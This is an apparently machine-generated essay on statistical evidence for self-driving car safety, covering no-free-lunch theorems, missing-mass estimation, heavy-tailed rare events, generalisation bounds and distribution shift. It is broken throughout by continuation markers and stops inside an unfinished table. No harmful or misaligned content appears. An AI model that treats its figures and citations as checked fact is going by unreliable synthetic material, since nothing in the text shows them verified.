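An exercise in the textbook shows that if there are at least k times as many possible inputs as training examples, the expected error in the worst case is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). This bound is 45% when k is 10 and approaches 50% as k grows. Possible camera images outnumber any training set by a far larger factor, so without further assumptions the guarantee for a vision system is barely better than random guessing.

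### Twenty kinds of situation, fifteen tested

A road test is not a learner, but the counting behind these theorems carries over. Suppose a vehicle's ODD contains 20 kinds of situation, and the vehicle either handles a kind every time or fails in it every time. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of passes and failures. Engineers test 15 kinds and the vehicle passes them all. That leaves 2⁵ = 32 patterns, or worlds, that fit the record:

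| Untested kinds in which the vehicle fails | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worlds | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

If the 32 worlds are weighted equally, the vehicle fails in an average of 2.5 of the five untested kinds. If it had failed all 15 tests, a different set of 32 worlds would fit the record, but the average would still be 2.5. Testing a sixteenth kind would help by leaving only four untested, but the vehicle would still fail in half of those four on average.

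This argument borrows the theorem's reasoning, but the theorem itself is about a learner's predictions. The match is closer if the safety assessor is the learner. Suppose one assessor predicts that a vehicle with 15 passes will pass every other kind of situation, and another predicts that it will fail every other kind. Averaged evenly over the 32 worlds, each is wrong about 2.5 kinds.

Cross-validation is the usual practice of comparing several learning methods on data held back from training and choosing the one that scores best. Wolpert also concludes that, averaged over all possible worlds, choosing the method that scores worst works just as well.

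### Why clean miles still count

The limit of 3/n from n clean miles applies to the average failure rate over the tested roads. It holds in every world and includes failures in situations the cars have never met. This is consistent with the argument above because the average weights each kind of situation by how often it comes up on those roads.

Suppose the five untested kinds together make up one in ten million of the encounters in city A, where an encounter is a single situation that a car has to deal with. The vehicle could fail every time in all five, and its overall failure rate would still be one in ten million, well within the limit of three in a million that a million encounters without a failure would establish. That limit would be correct for city A, but it would not bound the failure rate in a city where one of the five kinds turns up every day.

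Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, give an upper limit on a system's error rate on unseen cases: its overall error rate divided by the share of future cases that will be unseen. If the overall error rate is at most three in a million and one in ten million future cases will be unseen, this limit is 30, which rules nothing out because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If 10% of future cases were unseen, the limit would be 30 in a million.

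So the clean-mile limit does not cover situations that are rare on the tested roads, but newness alone does not exclude a situation. Described in enough detail, every encounter is new, because no two have exactly the same light, traffic and pedestrians. The limit applies to all of them as long as they come from the same profile. Roos and colleagues show the same for ordinary data sets. In one with 32,562 records, only 25 were repeats, and they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate on unseen cases was within 0.1 of the overall rate. They therefore call some conclusions drawn from the no-free-lunch theorems too pessimistic.

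Two calculations from the same test record can give very different failure rates, even though each follows correctly from its assumptions. Suppose a vehicle gets through a million encounters without a failure, and kinds of situation not yet seen make up 200 in every million encounters. If we give equal weight to every possible world that fits this record, the vehicle fails on average in half of those 200, or about 100 per million encounters. The clean-mile calculation gives an upper limit of three per million.

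95% confidence means that the method gives a correct limit at least 95% of the time, over the many records that testing could produce. In a typical world from the even draw, the vehicle fails in about half of all kinds of situation, including common ones, so it would almost never complete a million encounters without a failure. If it did, that record would be among the 5% or fewer for which the limit is too low.

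Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, objects to this way of reasoning. Many proofs in learning theory average over possible data while holding the world fixed, even though we know the data and not the world. Bayesian statisticians object to confidence levels in general for the same reason. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the even draw, which treats all possible worlds as equally likely, is the stranger choice. Under it, the best available rule does hardly better than the worst, so there is nothing worth learning.

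### Regularity is a premise

The main objection to applying these theorems to driving is that they assume every possible world is equally likely, whereas real streets, bodies and weather follow regular patterns. A car that can avoid a pedestrian in a blue coat can probably avoid one in a green coat. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report an earlier analysis in which the assumption amounts to a universe where learning is impossible. They argue that anyone who wants to use the assumption has to justify it, and that Wolpert hasn't done so. That seems right, so nobody should tell a regulator to expect failures in half of the untested situations.

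Wolpert replies that he uses the even draw as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend believing in it. Rejecting it proves very little, because the claim that the world is regular doesn't favor any particular method until someone says which regularities hold and why the method suits them. In one of his examples, Professor Smith's algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's in most past trials. Even the commonsense prediction that Smith's will keep winning assumes something about how future trials resemble past ones.

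Some researchers have tried to supply a general version of the missing assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives simple worlds more weight than complicated ones, measuring a world's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. With that weighting, some learners do very well whenever the world has structure, although no computer could run them exactly. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but points out that the weighting is itself an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take a similar view. They argue that learning theory justifies a method relative to a model the user supplies, and that any reason the user has to trust the model is also a reason to trust the result.

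The choice of premise can matter more than the tests. In the example with 15 passes, we could instead assume that the vehicle has the same unknown chance of passing each of the 20 kinds, with every value of that chance equally plausible beforehand. After the 15 passes, the probability that it fails the next kind is then 1/17, and the expected number of failures among the five untested kinds is 5/17, or about 0.3, compared with 2.5 under the even draw. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the difference comes entirely from assuming that the kinds resemble one another.

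Untested kinds of situation may not resemble the tested ones, because engineers don't choose at random which kinds to leave out. They tend to leave out those that are hard to stage or that nobody has thought of, and these may well be harder for the vehicle too. A safety case that relies on resemblance therefore needs to justify it.

The safety case also has to show that the vehicle responds similarly to similar situations, which isn't guaranteed even if the world itself is regular. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the Fraunhofer research institute and Volkswagen, compares neural networks with ordinary machine parts. A part has a small range of inputs, such as forces and torques, and physics gives engineers good reason to expect it to behave between two tested loads much as it did at each. An image-processing network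 can have millions of inputs, with training data that cover very few of their possible combinations. Tiny changes to an image can alter the network's output, and it is hard even to tell whether a new image lies between the tested ones or beyond them.

Engineers can still give the premise some support by building some regularities into a network and checking others. *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, by Condurache at the car-parts maker Bosch, gives the example that recognising an object shouldn't depend on how it is rotated. Engineers can build this into the network's design, or compare its outputs for rotated copies of an image while it is running. Such a check supports a narrow claim about rotation, but not a claim about snow, which hides lane markings, covers sensors and lengthens braking distances all at once.

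### Estimating the missing mass

A developer can at least estimate how much it has not yet seen. The missing mass is the total probability of all kinds of situation that have not yet appeared in the test record. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, recount. The Good-Turing estimate is very simple:

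estimated missing mass = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

This works because each encounter in the log can be treated as if it were the next one, with the rest of the log as the record so far. That encounter would be of a new kind exactly when its kind appears only once. The share of such encounters in the log therefore estimates how often the next encounter will be of a new kind.

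A kind with probability p is absent from n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the estimate exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n on average, which is a small error on the cautious side.

Suppose the service in city A logs a million encounters, and 200 kinds of encounter occur exactly once (statisticians call these singletons). The estimated missing mass is 200 in a million, or 0.02%, so about one encounter in 5,000 on the same roads will be of a kind the fleet has never met.

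The estimate also needs a margin of error. For any distribution, the missing mass exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−ε²n), a result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates from earlier work by McAllester and Ortiz and by Berend and Kontorovich. The number of singletons varies by chance as well, but changing one encounter can change it by at most two, and a standard inequality turns this into a second margin. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each gives, with 95% confidence:

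missing mass ≤ singletons/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln 40 / n)

For a million encounters, the margin is 0.46%. The upper limit is therefore about 0.48%, which is 24 times the estimate.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, this formula gives a wide margin because it must hold for every possible distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate lies between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For a million encounters, that is a typical error of about 0.08%. But errors that large arise when roughly four encounters in ten are singletons, and here only one in 5,000 is.

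For logs with many rare kinds, a common approximation of the standard error is √(singletons + 2 × kinds seen twice)/n. If 100 kinds appeared exactly twice, the standard error would be 20 per million and the 95% upper limit about 233 per million. This limit is much more useful than 0.48%, but it is only approximate. Statisticians are still improving the guaranteed margins, and *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) identifies cases where the best earlier bound was much too loose.

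A record with no singletons can still be missing some kinds of encounter. A kind that makes up one in ten million encounters has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million, and until it appears it adds nothing to the singleton count. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, note that no estimator can keep the ratio of estimated to true missing mass close to one for every distribution, however long the record. Even estimating how much one hasn't seen, with an error that is small relative to that amount, therefore requires some assumption about the distribution.

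### What the estimate is good for

For one version of the software on the same roads, the clean-mile limit is usually more informative. If a million encounters passed without a failure, the failure rate is at most three per million. A missing mass of 200 per million would allow a rate as high as 200 per million, if the vehicle failed in every new kind of situation.

The missing mass is more useful after a software update. An update makes the old record of passes and failures much weaker evidence, but the log still shows which situations come up on these streets and how often, though imperfectly, because a car that drives differently will provoke different behavior from other road users. Engineers can run the new version on the logged kinds of situation and use the missing mass as an allowance for kinds not in the log.

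That allowance is large compared with the rate of fatal crashes. If each mile contained one encounter, a missing mass of 200 per million would mean 20,000 encounters of new kinds in every 100 million miles. If the vehicle killed one person in about every 18,000 of these encounters, those deaths alone would reach Kalra and Paddock's human benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Cataloguing situations can reduce the problem, but the vehicle also has to handle uncatalogued ones very well.

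The estimate also applies only to the profile that produced the log. City A's estimate of 0.02% does not account for snow, because it never snows there. In city B, snowy miles alone make up 0.1% of the total, so at the same rate of one encounter per mile, the share of encounters unlike any in the log is at least five times that estimate. Putting an upper bound on the failure rate under a changed profile requires a separate assumption about how the two profiles differ.

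Even in city A, a fleet's log can make the missing mass look too small. Suppose a water main bursts and 40 cars drive past it in one afternoon. The log records 40 sightings of a single event that the fleet was unlikely to meet at all. Counting the burst main once would correctly make it a singleton. Perception errors have a similar effect. If the software mistakes an unfamiliar object for a familiar one, and engineers sort the log by the software's labels, the new kind of situation is not counted.

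### What counts as a kind

The number of singletons depends on how finely the situations are divided. Any urban fleet will have met "a pedestrian crosses the road" thousands of times, but "a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses from behind a parked van, at night, in rain, pushing a bicycle" might appear once or never. Ten features with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Making the descriptions more detailed can raise the missing mass from zero to close to 100%.

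In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured this effect in recordings from motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking, rather than in driving data. They calculated what share of the data belonged to states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Classifying the recordings by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised that to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of data in states with too few examples rose each time. Under a still finer division, about 95% of the data belonged to states with fewer than five examples. The share was also about 95% in hospital records sorted by diagnosis.

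The 95% figures are less striking than they look. The hospital data covered only 275 admissions, which will be thinly spread over almost any detailed list of diagnoses. One of the motion data sets came from two people, whose recordings were cut into overlapping five-second windows that are far from independent. Pal and colleagues also calculated the shares from observed frequencies, which give states that never appeared a probability of zero. But their general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because merging fine categories into coarser ones can only make coverage look better. A coarse list of situations therefore understates what is missing from a finer one.

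Ideally, the division would be fine enough that if the vehicle handles a few situations of one kind, it will handle the rest. But to say that a division meets this standard is to make a claim about the vehicle, and that claim is the same premise about regularity. The example with 20 kinds relied on it by supposing that the vehicle always passes or always fails within a kind. If a detector finds pedestrians in dark coats but misses those in reflective ones, "pedestrian at night" is too broad, and a thousand passes in that category may conceal a failure.

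### Koopman's heavy tail

When testing turns up a surprise, developers fix the software and resume driving. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may still leave dangerous surprises, however many times it is repeated, depending on how the remaining surprises are distributed. If a few kinds account for most of them, testing will find those kinds and engineers can fix them. If the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of extremely rare kinds together make up a substantial share, fixing the ones that turn up hardly changes the total.

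Two hypothetical fleets show the difference. Each drives a million miles and encounters an unexpected situation that its software can't handle about once every 1,000 miles. Engineers then fix the software for every kind of situation that appeared, and for simplicity we assume that every fix works perfectly.

| | 100 kinds, each once per 100,000 miles | A million kinds, each once per billion miles |
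|---|---|---|
| Surprises in a million miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 999 |
| Surprise rate before the fixes | one per 1,000 miles | one per 1,000 miles |
| Surprise rate after the fixes | one per 22 million miles | one per 1,001 miles |

In the fleet with 100 kinds, each kind appears about ten times on average, and the chance of missing any particular one is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. In the fleet with a million kinds, the engineers make about 1,000 fixes and remove only 0.1% of the problem. A manager who looked only at the number of surprises or the number of fixes couldn't tell the two fleets apart. The number of singletons distinguishes them. For the fleet with a million kinds, dividing 999 singletons by a million miles gives about one surprise per 1,001 miles, which is the rate that remains after the fixes.

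Real surprises probably differ in how rare they are. Suppose one kind occurs every 10,000 miles, ten kinds occur every 100,000 miles each, a hundred occur every million miles each, and so on up to 100,000 kinds that occur every billion miles each. All six groups contribute equally to the total rate of surprises. Each tenfold increase in test mileage then eliminates roughly one more group, so going from a million miles to ten million removes about a sixth of the original rate. Testing keeps reducing the rate, but each further reduction takes ten times as many miles as the previous one.

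Koopman's argument shows what follows if the tail is heavy, but it does not measure the tail of any real fleet. It is also too pessimistic if one fix covers many kinds of rare situation. A better model of how loose objects move might help with mattresses, ladders, traffic cones and objects that no car has yet met. A network trained on more varied data may handle unfamiliar cases without a specific fix. Not every surprise leads to a crash, because a car that can't interpret a situation can often slow down or stop. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes suggests that its cars get through most of what they meet on surface streets, whatever the shape of the tail, but it doesn't show how many kinds of rare situation remain.

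A developer could publish the share of its recent surprises that were of a kind it had seen before. If that share rises steadily with more driving, the tail of rare situations is getting thinner. If most surprises are still new after hundreds of millions of miles, finding and fixing more of them will achieve little, and the vehicle will need to recognise unfamiliar situations and respond safely. Koopman recommends building in that ability either way.

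### The curse of rarity

Rare events are a problem for training as well as for testing. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), argue that safety-critical events are so rare in ordinary driving that most of the data contain almost no information about them. Unlike the problem of the heavy tail, this one would remain even if there were only one kind of dangerous event.

Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples, adjusting their parameters a little after each batch. Suppose a critical event occurs once in a million miles and each batch contains 1,000 miles of randomly chosen driving. About 999 batches in 1,000 will contain no critical event, so the network learns nothing directly from them about handling one. When a batch does contain an event, the adjustment depends heavily on the details of that single case. On average the adjustments may point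 in the right direction, but they vary so much that the network needs an enormous number of batches to benefit.

Critical events become harder to collect as the vehicle improves. If an improvement halves their rate, engineers have to drive twice as far to collect the same number for the next round of training, just as they have to drive farther to measure a safer vehicle's failure rate.

Liu and Feng discuss one remedy, which is to train on data with a much higher share of critical events, either by discarding uneventful miles or by generating dangerous situations in simulation. Each example is then more informative, but someone has to decide which situations are dangerous, and a program that searches for them is subject to a no-free-lunch result of its own. The selected data also no longer follow the operational profile, so a 2% failure rate on them does not mean a 2% failure rate on the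 road. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often each selected situation occurs in actual driving.

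## Error bounds computed from training data

A developer usually has far more training data than test data, so it would be useful to get evidence of safety from the training data too. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a learned model's error on new data, computed from its training data. Mathematicians have been proving such bounds since at least 1971. The bounds are valid, but for the large neural networks that recognise objects on the road, they are still much too weak to serve as safety evidence.

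The limit of 3/n from n clean miles requires a system that the developer fixed before the test. It does not apply to results on the training examples, because training selects a model for doing well on them. A network that labels every training image correctly may have learned to recognise pedestrians, or it may have memorised the images.

### The price of choosing among models

Suppose training chooses one of K possible models, and the chosen model makes no errors on n independent training examples. A model with a true error rate above p has a chance of less than (1 − p)ⁿ of getting them all right, and (1 − p)ⁿ is at most e^(−pn). At most K models are that bad, so the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is at most K × e^(−pn). Adding up the probabilities in this way is called the union bound. If δ is the accepted chance of reporting a limit that is too low, the number of examples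 needed is:

n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / p

With a single model and a δ of 5%, this is the familiar 3/p. If the chosen model does make errors in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar result:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible models, but a neural network can take so many forms that even the logarithm is large. A small network with 100,000 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can take 2^3,200,000 different forms. The natural logarithm of that number is about 2.2 million, so a perfect training score supports an upper limit of p on the error rate only after about 2.2 million/p examples.

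### Counting behaviors with the VC dimension

If the parameters can take any value, K is infinite and the union bound fails. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this by counting the distinct patterns of outputs that the models produce on the data, instead of the models themselves. For example, a rule that brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance t has infinitely many possible values of t, but on 100 obstacles at different distances these values produce only 101 patterns of braking and not braking.

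The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of models, written d, is the largest number of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For the braking rule, d is 1, because no value of t makes the car brake for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer one. On n examples, a family can produce at most about (en/d)ᵈ patterns, so a term of roughly d × ln(n/d) takes the place of ln K. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, gives this version in its 2024 guidance on machine learning:

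gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The gap is the difference between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers and researchers at Airbus, Renault, Thales and other French organisations, gives the most quoted numbers for safety-critical systems. Its example for deep learning uses a VC dimension d of 10⁵ and a target gap of 10⁻⁵ between training error and true error. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap for n examples is about √(d/n), so n must be about 10⁵/(10⁻⁵)², or 10¹⁵. For comparison, if Waymo's cars had averaged 25 miles per hour over their 271.3 million miles and kept ten frames a second, they would have about 4 × 10¹¹ frames, most nearly identical to the one before.

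Even 10¹⁵ is an optimistic estimate, since EASA's formula, which keeps the logarithm, gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁶. The VC dimension of a typical network also grows at least as fast as its number of parameters, and some current vision models have hundreds of millions of parameters.

However, much of that total comes from dividing by the square of the tolerance, as happens when Hoeffding's inequality is applied to clean miles. A sharper VC bound, for models that make no training errors, requires about 5 × 10¹¹ examples. Testing a fixed model on new data requires only 300,000 examples without an error to establish the same limit, however many parameters the model has.

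Delseny and colleagues called the VC approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, and concluded that no current method could link error rates on a dataset to those in reality. That conclusion is too pessimistic about tests on fresh data. In their example, a detector misses one pedestrian in a million. If those million cases are independent, played no part in training and come from the same operational profile as the vehicle's use, the upper limit on the real miss rate is about 4.7 per million.

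### Why a perfect training score proves so little

A VC bound has to hold for every model in the family, including those that memorised the training data. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced such models in *Escaping Parameter Space* by training networks to read house numbers with a penalty that pushed apart their internal representations of images with the same label. The networks still labelled nearly all the training images correctly, but their accuracy on new images fell toward 10%, the level expected from guessing.

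A network of the same design, trained on the same images without the penalty, does far better on new images. Any bound that depends only on the design, the number of examples and the training score is the same for both networks. It must be close to 90% to be correct for the network that memorised its training images. A tighter bound must therefore use some property of the particular network that training produced.

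### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do this by charging for how far training has moved the model from a starting point. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over models, the prior Q₀. After training, the developer chooses another, the posterior Q, usually by adding random noise to the trained parameters. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from the standard theorem, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

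kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The errors are averages over models drawn from Q. On the left, kl measures how far apart two error rates are. On the right, KL(Q‖Q₀) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and is zero if they are the same. If the prior spreads its weight equally over K models and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them, KL is ln K, much as in the union bound. A developer who guesses well beforehand which models will fit gets a tighter bound. If the training error is zero, the bound on the true error is approximately the right-hand side.

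García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks to minimize guaranteed error bounds of this kind. On MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, the lowest bound was 31.5%. In one run, the bound was 33.5%, about twice the 16.3% error measured on test images. The training objective also made the network much less accurate than ordinary networks, which misread only about 1% of these digits.

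On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the paper's best limit on the error rate was 73.8%, compared with 90% for guessing, for a network with only about 10,000 parameters. A network with about 316,000 parameters had a limit of 75.8%, but much deeper networks, with nine or more layers, gave vacuous bounds, meaning limits that rule out nothing of interest. The paper presents its CIFAR-10 result as the first non-vacuous one for neural networks, but Göring and colleagues list a limit of 58.2% from 2022.

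García-Pérez and colleagues blame the KL term, which grows with the number of parameters even when the network computes something simple. In the MNIST runs with the best limit, KL was at least 6,400. The added noise also lowers accuracy, which fell to 67% when Göring and colleagues added a little noise to the parameters of one network. A simple rule that compared the noisy network's internal representations still classified 84% of the images correctly, so most of the useful structure had survived and the damage was largely in the last layer.

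The table compares what each method needs for a limit of one error in 100,000. The PAC-Bayes row assumes that KL stays at 6,400 as the data grow.

| Method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Fresh test of a fixed model, no errors | 300,000 |
| PAC-Bayes, no training errors | 640 million |
| Union bound, 100,000 parameters of 32 bits, no training errors | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| VC bound, d = 10⁵, no training errors | 5 × 10¹¹ |
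| VC bound, d = 10⁵, any training error | 10¹⁵ or more |

### The tightest bounds so far

Göring and colleagues obtained much lower limits in October 2026, all at 95% confidence:

| Task | Model | Error on test images | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| 100 kinds (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
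| 10 kinds (CIFAR-10) | Neighbor rule on DINOv2 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 kinds (ImageNet) | Neighbor rule on DINOv2 | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The ResNets are image networks trained from scratch, while DINOv2 is a large vision model pretrained on other data. The neighbor rule gives a new image the most common label among the labelled images whose representations in the model are most similar to its own. A 2021 bound for digits is slightly lower, at about 2.3%, but it applies to a network with random noise in its parameters, not a fixed one.

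These limits are low largely because they rely on held-out data. For the ResNets, Göring and colleagues trained five extra networks, each on four-fifths of the images, and used the remaining fifth to measure how often the neighbor rule was wrong and how often it disagreed with the extra network. They then measured, on unlabelled images, how often each extra network disagreed with the final one. Whenever the final network is wrong, at least one of this error and these two disagreements must have occurred, so its error rate is at most the sum of the three rates. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rates add up to 8.7%, and allowing for chance raises the limit to 12.4%. They could also have used the held-out images to measure each extra network's error directly, without the neighbor rule, which would usually give a lower limit.

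The DINOv2 limits are test-set bounds, loosened slightly to account for trying seven versions of the neighbor rule. PAC-Bayes bounds also resemble test-set bounds if the developer trains the prior on part of the data. García-Pérez and colleagues note that on tasks like CIFAR-10, this amounts to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, with additional mathematics.

An ordinary test gives an even tighter bound than 12.4%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and an error rate of 4.3% on that many fresh images gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7%.

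To compare any of these limits with what driving needs, one has to convert errors per image into failures per hour. Delseny and colleagues assume one obstacle to recognise per minute in a city and one per hour in the countryside, so the same detector fails 60 times as often in the city. At the city rate, a limit of 1.4% allows 0.84 recognition failures per hour. At 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate for human driving that Kalra and Paddock used is about one death per 3.7 million hours. To match that rate, the rest of the safety case would have to show that only about one recognition failure in three million is fatal.

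These results are only partly due to the mathematics. A 0.9% error rate is itself far too high, and no valid method can certify a model as better than it is. The datasets are also small. Even a perfect score on 10,000 fresh images gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate, which on the same assumptions is still about one failure every 56 hours.

### Proposals to use the bounds in certification

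In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed including a generalisation bound in the safety calculation. Engineers would train a classifier, measure its errors in controlled experiments and compute a bound. If the bound was too high, they would add data, especially difficult cases, and repeat. Once it was low enough, they would work out how a wrong classification could lead to a hazard and combine the bound with the other causes. The total would have to stay below a tolerable hazard rate.

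This is more ambitious than usual practice, since the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, doesn't require an explicit probability of software failure. It also gives the error rate a definite place in the argument. But Kaindl and Kramer describe their work as a vision paper and don't work through an example. They acknowledge that the bounds available to them were off by orders of magnitude, and that adding hand-picked difficult cases may break the assumption that training and operation follow the same distribution.

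The loop also has a statistical problem. If each round's bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and engineers stop at the first bound that passes, the chance of accepting a wrong bound within ten rounds could be as high as 50%. Allowing each round only a 0.5% chance would fix this but make each bound higher.

In aviation, EASA worked with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing an autonomous autopilot, on how to certify neural networks. In a joint 2020 report, they described a development process that uses generalisation bounds, though their work relied on certain assumptions and a single use case. They also found that the bounds for large models such as neural networks were often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data.

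EASA's guidance nonetheless says that applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and verify them on test data. EASA allows that sharper bounds may come, and in the meantime accepts bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. An applicant can therefore meet the objective with a test-set bound, which is sensible but makes very little use of learning theory. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work under human oversight, so it doesn't settle what a driverless vehicle would need. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

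### Choosing the best of 1,000 versions

The union bound is more useful for a problem that arises in every development program. Suppose engineers run 1,000 candidate versions of the driving software on the same recorded miles. Assume, generously, that the replay shows exactly what each version would have done on the road. The engineers pick a version that had no failures and report a limit of 3/n.

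That limit is no longer valid at 95% confidence. If all 1,000 versions had exactly the human death rate, each would have a 5% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death, so about 50 of them would do so on average. To keep the chance of a wrong limit at 5%, the formula requires:

n = (ln 1,000 + ln 20) / p = 9.9/p

For the human death rate, that raises the requirement from 275 million clean miles to about 909 million. With a million candidates, the requirement would be 16.8/p miles. The calculation allows for the worst case, in which different versions fail in different places. If the versions are nearly identical, they tend to pass or fail together, and choosing among them requires fewer extra miles. The engineers can also use the old miles to choose a version and then test only that version on new ones, which brings the requirement for the new miles back to 3/p.

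This works only if the engineers choose the list of candidates before they see any results. Usually they correct the failures they find and run the same test again, which in effect turns the test data into training data. In the earlier example of a fleet facing a million equally rare kinds of surprise, the corrected software would have a perfect score on the recorded miles. The formula for a fresh test would then give an upper limit of one surprise per 333,000 miles, but the actual rate would still be one per 1,001 miles.

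EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set and require a new, independent one. For a fleet that updates its software often, this means the engineers must keep collecting miles they have not yet studied, or limit how much they can learn from each test. A team that sees only whether a version passed can tune its software to the test far less than one that sees every failure.

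### When a bound from training data is worth having

Even when labelled data seem too scarce to hold any back, which is the obvious case for computing a bound from training data, a held-out test can give a tighter bound. A developer with 1,000 labelled recordings of pedestrians in snow could train on half and test on the other half. If the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6%. The PAC-Bayes theorem above, applied to all 1,000 recordings, gives at best 0.7%, and only if training does not move the model from its prior. The held-out test gives the better guarantee even though training on half the data may well produce a worse model.

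Bounds are more useful when a developer has tested a model and then retrained it on all the data, including the test set, which leaves no labelled examples for testing the final model. The last step of Göring and colleagues' method still works in this case. The final model's error is at most the tested model's error plus the rate at which the two models disagree, and the developer can measure that rate using only unlabelled images, which a fleet collects in enormous numbers.

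Error bounds can also guide design. Kaindl and Kramer note that some bounds rank models in roughly the right order even when the values are far too high, which could help engineers choose between models. Göring and colleagues' three rates show where a network is weak. A small vision network on CIFAR-100 had high values for all three, which is a good reason to distrust it. One of these rates, the disagreement between networks trained on slightly different data, was 35.4%.

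None of this extends a guarantee to new conditions. Göring and colleagues say that their method covers distribution shift because it gives a non-vacuous limit of 43.0% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of images for the same 1,000 categories. But they computed that limit from labelled images in the new collection, rather than predicting it from the old one. The service in city A could get a limit for snow only by collecting and labelling examples of snow.

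## Carrying a measured error rate into a different environment

City A's 300 million clean miles limit the rate of fatal crashes there to 10⁻⁸ per mile, or one per 100 million miles. In city B, 99.9% of miles are just like those in city A and 0.1% are in snow, so the failure rate there is a weighted average:

rate in B = 0.999 × rate on dry roads + 0.001 × rate in snow

A test record from dry roads puts a bound on the failure rate there, but as far as the record shows, the rate in snow could be anything from 0 to 1. A difference between the operational profile in testing and the one in use is called a distribution shift. Mathematicians have proved several bounds on how much a shift can raise a failure rate, but each requires some information about the new environment, which may be as hard to get as the failure rate itself.

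### If nothing is known about snow

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two profiles give to any set of situations. Let A(x) and B(x) be the frequencies of situation x in the two cities, and let f(x) be the probability that the vehicle fails in it. If each mile counts as one situation, then:

rate in B − rate in A = sum over all x of (B(x) − A(x)) × f(x)

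Situations that are rarer in city B can only reduce this sum. For the others, f(x) is at most 1, so together they add no more than the sum of their increases in frequency, which equals the total variation distance. Therefore:

rate in B ≤ rate in A + total variation distance

For our two cities the distance is 0.001, since the share of miles driven in snow rises from zero to 0.1%. The limit for city B is 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻³, or about one fatal crash per 1,000 miles. That is around 90,000 times the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

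A taxi surely wouldn't have a fatal crash in every mile of snow, but the reasons for believing this have to come from outside city A's record, such as from the physics of braking or tests on a closed track. Another 300 million miles in city A without a fatal crash would lower the limit for city B only from 0.00100001 to 0.001000005.

### What 300,000 miles in snow would add

Suppose snow must add no more than 10⁻⁸ to the service's failure rate in city B. Since 0.001 of the miles are driven in snow, the failure rate in snow must be at most 10⁻⁸/0.001 = 10⁻⁵. By the 3/p rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes 300,000 miles in snow without a failure.

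| Clean miles in snow | 95% limit on the rate in snow | Most that snow can add to city B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³ |
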